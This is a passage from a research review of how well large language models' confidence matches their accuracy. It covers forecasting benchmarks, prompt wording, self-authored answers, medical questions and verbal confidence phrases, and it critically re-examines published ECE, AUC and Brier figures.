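### What the pooled figures leave open

KalshiBench's ECE covers all fields together. Nel reports 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.28 to 0.40 for four other models, but the higher figures probably reflect the same confusion about the confidence number. Nel's prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% for only one of 300 questions, even though only 40% of the events happened and its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time.

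As a check, the published calibration bins can be used to calculate how accurate the models would be if every probability above 50% counted as a "yes" and every one below as a "no". The result should be close to the accuracy of the models' actual answers.

| Model | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy implied by the numbers | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 66% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 51% | 0.298 |
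| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 52% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 41% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 46% | 0.284 |

Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers. The other four models seem to have often stated their confidence in the answer they chose, which would inflate their ECE. If GPT-5.2 always did this, it was about 80% confident and 65% accurate, so it was overconfident by 15 points. That is serious, but much less than its ECE of 0.395 suggests. Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning worsens calibration is therefore doubtful.

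Claude's ECE of 0.12 is more credible. Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time. But the pooled figure doesn't show whether this occurred in every field. The low probabilities could have been wrong mainly in politics, for instance, and the high ones mainly in sport.

Prophet Arena's pooled results look much better. Across 1,367 events, ECE was 0.030 for o3, 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.165 for DeepSeek-R1, the worst of the 23 models and variants. But 76% of the events were about sport and only 7% about politics. If politics also made up 7% of the individual forecasts, a model that was off by 30 points on politics and perfectly calibrated on everything else would have a pooled ECE of only about 0.02. By contrast, the main question set in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*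 (2026) has 6,163 questions on politics and 439 on sport, so we can't infer much about pooled results from one source using those from the other.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the mix of fields affected their results, using smaller sets with less sport. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 in the original mix to 0.128 in a set with equal shares of sport, entertainment, politics and everything else. The market's score also improved, from 0.188 to 0.149, so the other fields were apparently easier for traders too. The five models ranked in the same order as before. But Yang and colleagues report only Brier scores for these sets, so calibration by field remains unknown.

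Good calibration is easier on Prophet Arena partly because many of its events have several possible outcomes, each counted as a separate forecast. Suppose a model forecasts which of 30 basketball teams will win a championship. If its probabilities add up to 100%, they average 1/30, and exactly one team in 30 wins. The signed gap between the average forecast and the actual rate is therefore zero, however little the model knows about basketball. In Yang and colleagues' test, the probabilities added up correctly in at least 99% of such events. Probabilities that add up correctly can't be too high or too low on average, the problem that caused large errors on census and hospital data, but a model can still be too sure of the favourite.

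Second, the models were given the market prices. A model that mostly repeats them will be about as well calibrated as the traders, even if it can't forecast well without them. Copying can't fully explain the models' calibration, since most of them had a lower ECE than the market's 0.069. They generally gave less extreme probabilities than the traders, which may have helped. But users still can't infer from these results how well calibrated a model will be on a question without a market price.

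Calibration can differ between models even within one sport, and averaging their forecasts can hide this because opposite errors cancel. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the football forecasts of seven model versions and found that the averages broadly matched how often the outcomes occurred. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on the tournament's 104 matches and found that their predictions were similar but their calibration differed sharply.

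### Adding news and rewording the question

In Karkar and Chopra's test, adding news lowered ECE for all four models in finance and raised it for all four in entertainment, geopolitics and technology. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all four models received the same questions and snippets.

Two examples show how news can mislead the model. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model correctly answered "no" without news, but "yes" when given headlines about a likely increase. Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered "yes", but it switched to "no" after reading search results about a truck show with the same initials.

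Yang and colleagues found that giving the models news improved their Brier scores on average. News seemed to help more in politics than in entertainment or sport. When the models already had market prices, adding news changed the average score only slightly.

Rewording the instructions mattered less. On 100 events, Yang and colleagues compared their usual prompt with a shorter version, a longer one and one rewritten by another model. GPT-5's ECE stayed between 0.016 and 0.028, and Llama 4 Scout's between 0.134 and 0.167. The effect was larger when they asked GPT-5 for a plain yes or no ten times and used the share of "yes" answers in place of its stated probability. Its ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.071 and its Brier score from 0.165 to 0.239.

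### Good calibration on three cybersecurity tests

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Scalable Delphi*, in which Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked five models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at hacking and security tasks. For each estimate, they hid one agent's success rate on a benchmark and showed the model the other agents' rates and descriptions of the agents. Each model answered as five different experts, and Lorenz and Fritz averaged the five estimates. The table gives ECE and, in brackets, the average size of the error, both in percentage points.

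| Model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.6 (5.7) | 4.1 (4.5) | 2.6 (5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8 (6.1) | 3.0 (4.9) | 2.2 (4.9) |
| GLM-5 | 2.2 (6.3) | 4.0 (4.2) | 2.1 (5.0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5 (5.9) | 2.3 (4.0) | 3.4 (5.8) |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 4.0 (7.3) | 3.0 (10.8) | 4.5 (6.0) |

No ECE exceeds 4.5 points. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each success rate comes from 40 tasks, every ECE is within the range that a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance. On CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks per agent, the ECEs are small but too large to be explained by chance alone.

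Llama-4 Maverick did clearly worse on Cybench, with an average error of 10.8 points. Its ECE there was only 3.0 because it overestimated some agents and underestimated others, and these errors cancelled within the bins.

This task was easier than forecasting single events, partly because a success rate averages over many attempts, so luck affects it much less than it affects one match or election. The other agents' scores also gave the models a good idea of the overall level. Even so, the models did better than guessing the average of those scores, which would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

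Most of that came from knowing the agents. With full information, the estimates had correlations with the true success rates of 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates no longer rose with the true rates. Memorized scores don't seem to be the main explanation. When asked to give Cybench results from memory alone, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. Both were off by less than 5 points in the main test.

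These results show that models can be well calibrated on several similar tasks when the subject is familiar and they have comparable cases to work from. But all three benchmarks measure AI agents on security tasks, so they don't test whether the same models would be as well calibrated in politics or finance. The plausible ranges that the models gave with their estimates were also less reliable. Depending on the benchmark, only 39% to 80% of the ranges contained the true success rate.

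## The same question asked in different ways

A model's measured confidence in an answer can vary a great deal with how the question is asked, even when the correct answer stays the same. A new prompt may change what the model reports, so that it states 90% confidence that Paris is the capital of France after one wording and 70% after another. Or the prompt may change which quantity the researchers are measuring.

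Token probabilities are the clearest case of the second. For a question q, a prompt t and an answer a, the token probability is

$$P(a \mid q, t),$$

the chance that the model writes exactly those words after that prompt. If a prompt invites full sentences, the one-word answer "Paris" becomes less likely even if the model has no doubt about the capital. The chance that "Paris" is right doesn't depend on t at all. Stated confidence is supposed to estimate that chance, so it should stay the same when only the prompt changes.

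Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the answer fixed. If they also keep the stated confidence and remeasure only the token probability after a different prompt, any change comes from the measurement. If they instead reword the request for the model's confidence in that answer, any change is in what the model reports. Many comparisons support neither conclusion because the new prompt also changes the answers. The census test, where asking for a number instead of a lettered choice lowered ECE, has this problem.

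### One answer, several token probabilities

In *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 4,000 short questions from four sets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions, and school and college subjects. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then calculated the token probability of that same guess after several other prompts, using the geometric mean over its tokens. The guess, its correctness and the stated confidence stayed the same throughout.

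| What the model reads before the guess | Mean token probability | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The question, then the word "Guess:" | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess is added | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| The layout of the confidence prompt is added | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| The request for a probability is added | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The mean token probability of the same guesses rose from 15% after the question alone to 73% after the full prompt. Leaving out the misconception questions, the models got 49% right, so they look underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second. Most of the increase came from the instruction to give only a short guess, presumably because chat models otherwise tend to answer in sentences.

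The choice of prompt also affects whether token probability or stated confidence looks better. Stated confidence, with an average AUC of 0.70, ranked answers better than token probabilities measured after the question alone but worse than those measured after the full prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.29 on average, and it changed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In an earlier version of the study, with three model families, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.03 lower than that of token probability after the question alone but 0.06 higher after the confidence prompt.

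The problem also occurred in larger models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference in ECE changed by 0.34 on average. On multiple-choice questions, where both prompts ask for a single letter, the change was at most 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it was 0.15 and 0.34 on the two sets tested.

Measured calibration also depends on what counts as a right answer. Kim and Kang normally accepted a guess that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell by 11 points, which brought it closer to the low token probabilities measured after the question alone and further from the high stated confidence. The difference in ECE between the two confidence measures shifted by 0.18 in favour of token probability. Replacing ECE with other measures of calibration error changed the difference by less than 0.03.

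Recalibration doesn't solve the problem unless the prompt stays the same. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the token probabilities from one prompt and applied it to the probabilities from the other. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted to the prompt being used. The average difference was 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the method and on which prompt the correction was fitted to. A company that sets a confidence threshold in testing and later edits its prompt would have to set the threshold again.

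### Confidence in a plausible wrong answer

To measure stated confidence, Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with an answer they chose and had the model write only the probability. When they inserted the model's own guess as a check, 97% of the stated values stayed the same. Inserting an answer therefore has little effect by itself, and changes seen with other answers reflect the model's response to those answers.

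The models gave the reference answer only 6 points more confidence on average than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of these pairs both got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. The models could recognize answers that made no sense. When the inserted answer came from a different question, average confidence was 18%, compared with 76% for a plausible wrong answer. (These two averages come from different sets of questions.)

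The models' confidence in an answer depended more on its wording than on whether it was right. The trivia set lists several accepted names for each answer. The models gave the main name 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, and the main name was also much closer to what they would have written. They gave the right answer under that alternative name 2 points less confidence than a plausible wrong answer.

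*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence for why stated confidence and token probability can behave so differently. The researchers altered a model's internal state at the last token before its answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the model based its stated confidence on those probabilities, the alteration should have changed that confidence, but it had no effect. The state that did influence stated confidence formed after the answer. The researchers conclude that the model separately judges how well the question and answer fit together, rather than doing so as part of producing the answer. That would explain why a plausible wrong answer gets high confidence.

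### Whose answer it is

Chatbots receive a conversation in a format that marks which text came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this format to test whether models favour their own answers. For each question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they presented each of the four options either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Then they measured the model's confidence that the option was correct.

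Confidence was measured in three ways. In the first, the model judged whether the answer was true, and the token probability of "true" was used as its confidence. In the second, it stated a percentage. In the third, it chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were converted to numbers. The table shows how many points more confident the models were in an answer when it was presented as their own.

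| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of these six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract is the average across six models for phrases, in percentage points. The difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B, while Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence hardly changed. Chatbots' well-known tendency to agree with their users would have the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers.

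A model might also be overconfident in its own answers because it may be worst at noticing its own mistakes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models of every size they tested could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. But this can't explain the MMLU results, because the answers were identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the model reports its confidence.

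Authorship may not be the only cause. In one condition, the model is told to answer a question and is then asked about "your answer". In the other, it is given a question "with answer" and is asked about "the answer". The wording changes along with the speaker, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Kim and Kang found a much smaller preference for a model's own answers when authorship wasn't mentioned. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's.

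As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose showing the model its answer as if the user had written it and then asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 when confidence was measured as the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. But three of the four options they presented for each question were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would also lower ECE. Their tests on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options are more convincing, because the models' answers weren't wrong by design. ECE still fell by 0.06 to 0.18 on average in those tests.

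The remedy leaves a lot of overconfidence. Since exactly one of the four options is right, a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. The study also doesn't report AUC, so we can't tell whether the remedy helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones or only lowers its confidence.

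### Rewording the instructions

Authorship is a large change compared with rewording "answer the question" as "provide an answer to the question". Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten such variants with 11 models and ten ways of measuring confidence, on four sets of open-ended questions. Their measure of robustness is

$$\text{robustness} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i,$$

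where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence on question i across the prompts that produced an answer with the same meaning. A robustness of 1 means that rewording never changes the confidence.

Stability uses the same formula, but the prompt stays fixed and the model answers ten times with some randomness. The standard deviation covers the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity concerns answers with different meanings. For each question, let $b_i$ be the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, and $w_i$ the average difference within the largest group. Then

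$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |b_i-w_i|.$$

A confidence measure with zero sensitivity varies no more between different answers than between different wordings of the same answer.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee robustness. The model in the earlier example got 95% right on one task and 65% on another. Its pooled ECE is zero whether it states 80% confidence throughout or matches its confidence to each task. If it states 80% throughout after one prompt but matches each task after another, its confidence changes by 15 points on every question. The standard deviation for each question is 7.5 points, so the robustness is 0.925.

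The next table shows five of the ten measures on the SciQ science questions, averaged over the models. Answer probability is the token probability of the answer's text. The last two use the model's internal state. One is calculated from its attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and the other comes from a small classifier trained to recognize right answers.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
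|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Attention score | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Trained classifier | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Answer probability had a fairly low ECE of 0.08, but its standard deviation across rewordings was 6 points on average. For example, the standard deviation would be 6 points if half the prompts gave 74% and the other half 86%. A threshold of 80% would then accept or reject the same answer depending on how the prompt was worded. Some of this variation may come from answers that mean the same thing but use different words.

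Still, most measures changed little across Xia and colleagues' ten prompts. Kim and Kang may have found large shifts because they varied whether the prompt required a brief answer, which had the largest effect on token probabilities in their study. Xia and colleagues required a brief answer in all ten prompts, so their results don't show that the measures are robust to a prompt that allows full sentences.

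Stated confidence was even more robust, but this means little because the number rarely changes. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, its robustness was 0.98 and its ECE 0.61. Its sensitivity on SciQ was only 0.03, so the models gave much the same number whichever answer they produced. This agrees with Kim and Kang's finding about plausible wrong answers.

The usual measures can miss low sensitivity. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a right answer varied evenly from 0 to 100%. They gave each question a confidence score equal to that chance, regardless of which answer was given. The scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83, but zero sensitivity. Such scores help a user decide which questions to pass to an expert, but they can't help the user choose between two answers to the same question.

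High sensitivity isn't necessarily good either, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. In the same simulation, a measure that randomly gave 0 or 100% had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as the probability of "true" had on SciQ, but its stability of 0.72 showed that it was a poor measure. A useful measure must be stable and sensitive, and must give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

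### Warnings about missing information

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, added warnings to 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and to answer cautiously if unsure. A separate test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean stated confidence.

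| Model | Original question | Strongest warning | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83%, 81% | 84%, 80% | 19%, 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 91% | 80%, 90% | 38%, 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71%, 90% | 68%, 86% | 37%, 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75%, 91% | 75%, 90% | 16%, 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50%, 99% | 50%, 97% | 24%, 100% |

The strongest warning lowered confidence by only 1 to 4 points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, and their abstract refers to falling accuracy. But accuracy barely changed in their results, because the warning was added without changing the question, the options or the right answer. A model whose accuracy stays at 83% should keep stating about 83% confidence, whatever the warning. Because only the warning changed, the test does isolate its effect on what the models reported. To find out whether models respond to missing information,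 researchers would have to delete clinical details that the answer depends on.

### Questions without a right option

Removing the right option changes the task as well as the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 with models of up to 52 billion parameters, measuring confidence by token probabilities. When the model only had to choose a lettered option, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 worked examples.

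Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can do well on ordinary multiple-choice questions just by comparing the options. The probabilities of the letters measure this comparison. Suppose a model gives the right option 80% and the others 12%, 5% and 3%. If another option replaces the right one and the model gives the replacement 0%, the remaining probabilities must now add up to 100%. The 12% then becomes 12/20, or 60%, although the model is no more confident than before that this option is correct. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in which models also did much worse once "None of the above" replaced the right option.

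Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an option separately from the alternatives by asking about one option at a time. Kadavath and colleagues showed models a single answer and asked whether it was true or false. Their largest model was again well calibrated, except for some overconfidence near 0 and 100%. When the models judged answers they had written themselves, the probability they gave to "true" was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, but adding examples improved the calibration.

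Removing an option raises the probabilities of the remaining letters because they must add up to 100%, but this can't explain stated confidence in the medical test, since a model's stated number doesn't have to rise. When the right option was removed, GPT-5's stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 19%. It had been the best-calibrated model on the original questions, and it was now overconfident by 50 points. Llama 3 stated 97% confidence on average, although the token probability of its chosen letter averaged only 28%, barely more than the 25% that an even split between four options would give.

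The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they are. "Insufficient information" wasn't really true, because the questions still contained everything needed to work out the answer. "None of the above" would have been accurate. It's also unclear what confidence in that option means. A model that chooses it could state 95% because it is sure that information is missing, or 20% because it is unsure of the diagnosis. Tahermazandarani and colleagues scored both as the probability that the choice was right.

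*CLEAR* (2026) separated these two meanings by offering 17 models two extra options on medical questions, one for rejecting every listed answer and one for "I don't know". On average, the models chose "I don't know" only 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the question set. Adding that option still changed how often they chose wrong answers. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, its rate of wrong choices rose by 7% on one question set and fell by 6% on another. Without that reasoning, the rate fell by 2% on the first set and rose by 3% on the second.

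## The same words of confidence on different question sets

A chatbot may say that it is "fairly certain" instead of giving a percentage. If answers marked "fairly certain" were right 65% of the time on every kind of question, users could learn to read the phrase as 65%.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether phrases of confidence have a stable accuracy across question sets in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They told each model to include one such phrase in its answer, then calculated how often the answers with each phrase were right. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 of its answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers (65%) were right.

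### Seven models on seven question sets

The study covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all from 2024. Two of the question sets test general knowledge, and the others cover common sense, maths, medicine, law and the mixed exam subjects of MMLU.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a phrase expressing confidence keeps its meaning across question sets. They measured how often answers containing the phrase were correct on one set, then used that figure as the confidence of new answers containing it. The table gives the ECE for new questions from the same set and from a different one. The last column is for models that stated a percentage instead of using a phrase.

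| Model | Phrases, same set | Phrases, different set | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Moving to a different question set more than doubled the average ECE, from 0.08 to 0.18. The phrases then did about as badly as percentages. The phrases' advantage within a set isn't surprising, because labelled questions from that set determined what each phrase meant, while the percentages weren't corrected in this way.

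A phrase's accuracy varied across the seven sets with a standard deviation of 16% of the mean for GPT-4o and 31% for Qwen2.5 7B. For a phrase that is right 75% of the time on average, that is about 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and 23 for Qwen. The paper shows the accuracy of individual phrases, such as GPT-4o's "probably" and "quite certainly", only as colours in a chart.

The ranking of the phrases by accuracy also varied between question sets. A phrase that marks more accurate answers than another on legal questions may mark less accurate ones on medical questions. The average correlation between the rankings on two sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. Some phrases occurred only ten times in a set, which leaves a wide margin of error, but the correlation was still 0.21 among phrases with at least 100 uses.

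Liu and colleagues also fault the models for hardly ever using phrases with an accuracy below 10%. That seems unfair, because three of the seven sets had yes-or-no questions. When a model's confidence in one answer to such a question is only 10%, it should give the other answer.

### How a phrase's accuracy depends on difficulty

The accuracy of a phrase mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is hard to avoid. Let a be the model's accuracy on a set. Let λ be the share of its right answers that contain the phrase, divided by the share of its wrong answers that do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with the phrase is right are

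$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{phrase})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{phrase})} = \lambda\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Suppose λ is 3 on every question set, so the phrase separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on each. Answers given with the phrase are then right 96% of the time on a set where the model's overall accuracy is 90%, 75% where it is 50%, and 56% where it is 30%.

For the phrase to mean 75% everywhere, the model would have to use it differently on each set. If overall accuracy is 50%, the phrase should be three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, but if accuracy is 90%, it should be three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The same words would mark the model's better answers on hard questions and its worse answers on easy ones, so the model would need an accurate estimate of how hard the questions are for it. The results on life tables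 and logic puzzles showed that models often adjust too little to difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also compared an easy and a hard set of maths problems. The correlation between the two sets' rankings of phrases was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Both correlations are low, but higher than the models' averages over all pairs of the seven sets (0.12 and 0.11), so the rankings may be slightly more consistent within one subject.

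### Phrases and the model's internal confidence

Even if a model always uses a phrase at the same level of confidence, the phrase's accuracy can also change because the model is overconfident on some question sets. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore compared phrases with an estimate of the model's internal confidence instead of with correctness. They had each model answer each question 20 more times, and another model judged whether each new answer agreed with the original. The estimate is the share that agreed, with unclear cases counting half. A phrase's value on a question set is the average of these estimates over the sentences that contain it.

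The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. The table gives the values for four phrases that Qwen3-32B used. SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and many PopQA questions are about obscure people and works. HaluEval asks whether a given answer contains made-up information. MMLU and SciQ are exam questions.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
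|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 58% | 66% | 67% | 94% | 96% |
| "likely" | 57% | 63% | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| "might" | 61% | 55% | 46% | 87% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 50% | 24% | 85% | 86% |

Internal confidence was much higher for answers marked "possibly" on SciQ (86%) than for answers marked "probably" on SimpleQA (58%). On HaluEval, most of the repeated answers contradicted the answers marked "possibly".

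The 11 sets differ in subject, format and difficulty, so the study can't isolate the effect of each. Difficulty seems to matter, because for eight of the models the correlation between a phrase's internal confidence and the model's accuracy on the set was at least 0.6. The evidence on format is mixed. The gap between Qwen's "likely" and "possibly" was 42 points on one set of yes-or-no judgements and 36 on another, but at most 18 on the other nine sets. However, one of those nine, SuperGLUE, also has many yes-or-no questions, and its gap was only 8 points.

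Liu and Cohan measured a phrase's stability by taking its average internal confidence on one group of questions and calculating how far the internal confidence of new answers with the same phrase was from that average. Even a perfectly stable phrase has some error by this measure, because individual answers vary around the average. GPT-5's error was 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 on questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 8 to 12 points.

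Gemini's phrases were more stable partly because they all went with nearly the same internal confidence. Within a question set, the standard deviation of confidence across phrases was only 8% of the mean. If every phrase goes with 90% confidence on every set, the phrases are stable but uninformative.

Most of the agreement between question sets in how the phrases ranked came from the difference between hedged answers and plain ones, which contain no confidence phrase. Liu and Cohan counted plain answers as one of the categories. With that category included, the median correlation between sets was 0.77, which looks much more consistent than in the earlier study. Without it, the median was 0.39, and GPT-5's correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33. The difference between hedged and plain answers isn't reliable everywhere either. On SciQ, GPT-5's plain answers had an average internal confidence of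 74%, lower than the 81% for answers with "most likely".

The method also counts some words as hedges when they don't express doubt, such as "often" in GPT-5's statement that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae.

### When the phrase and the signal disagree

A phrase's accuracy equals the model's average internal confidence when it uses the phrase, minus the signed gap. Suppose a model says "likely" whenever its internal confidence is 80%. Those answers are right 80% of the time on one question set but 50% on another, where the model often repeats the same mistake. Liu and Cohan's method would show the phrase to be perfectly stable, while Liu and colleagues' method would show a shift of 30 points. Teaching the model to choose its words better wouldn't help, because its internal confidence is too high on the second set.

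A phrase can also be equally reliable on two question sets even though the model attaches it to different levels of internal confidence. For example, the model might say "likely" at 80% internal confidence on one set and at 95% on the other. If it is well calibrated on the first set but overconfident by 15 points on the second, the answers it calls "likely" are right 80% of the time on both. Correcting the overconfidence would help the user only if the model also changed its choice of words.

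If both the internal confidence and its signed gap stay the same across question sets, users can learn once what the phrase means and rely on it. If both change, a correction for one set is of little use on the next. The two studies can't show which case is most common, because only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both and most of the question sets differ.

### Putting a given probability into words

Another way to isolate the choice of words is to give the model the probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) showed nine models 100 estimates of the chance of an event. The event was a flood next year, cancer, a drug allergy, a winning bet, a good restaurant or a sighting of the northern lights. The estimates centred on values from 5% to 95%, and a number k, from 50 to 950, set how tightly they clustered. The models chose one of seven phrases for how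 likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

The paper's calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. It takes every pair of cases that received different phrases and gives 1 point if the order is right, half a point if the numbers are equal and 0 if the order is wrong. If J is the total and $J_{\max}$ the number of pairs, the score is

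$$S = \frac{J}{J_{\max}}\cdot\frac{\log g}{\log 7},$$

where g is the number of phrases the model used. The second factor penalizes a small vocabulary. A model that uses only three phrases can score at most 0.56, even if it always puts them in the right order.

For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and the weakest model 0.18. The score depends only on order, so despite its name it is closer to AUC than to calibration as defined earlier. A model that called a 60% chance "very unlikely" and a 70% chance "unlikely" would lose no points. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the phrases with probability ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 points on average, so it used them in roughly the standard sense.

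No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Giving the models the centre of the estimates and k directly didn't help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

The test exaggerates this weakness. It treats a higher k as greater certainty, but the spread of the estimates also depends on where they centre. Estimates around 5% with k = 50 have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while those around 55% with k = 150 have one of about 4 points. A model loses points if it labels the first group more certain because its numbers are closer together. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance instead of k, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The largest standard deviation in the test is also only about 7 points, so there is little reason to choose "completely uncertain", yet the score penalizes a model for not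 using it.

The subject changed most models' scores, although the numbers came from the same distributions. No subject was consistently harder, and neither the stakes nor the number of people affected explained the differences. GPT-5.4 was nearly unaffected, so it can evidently use likelihood phrases consistently across subjects when it is given the probability and a fixed list of phrases. This doesn't show that it would be as consistent when expressing confidence in its own answers.

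### How readers understand the phrases

In survey data that Liu and Cohan cite, the median reader took "likely" to mean 70%, and half of the readers put it between 65% and 75%. If Qwen3-32B's internal confidence matched its accuracy, the median reader would trust "likely" too much on SimpleQA, where the word corresponds to 57% internal confidence, and too little on SciQ, where it corresponds to 96%.

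People agree less about some other words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on expressions of uncertainty, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. If two events are equally common, they read it as a higher probability for the one with more serious consequences. These adjustments depend on the event, so they may not match changes in a model's accuracy.

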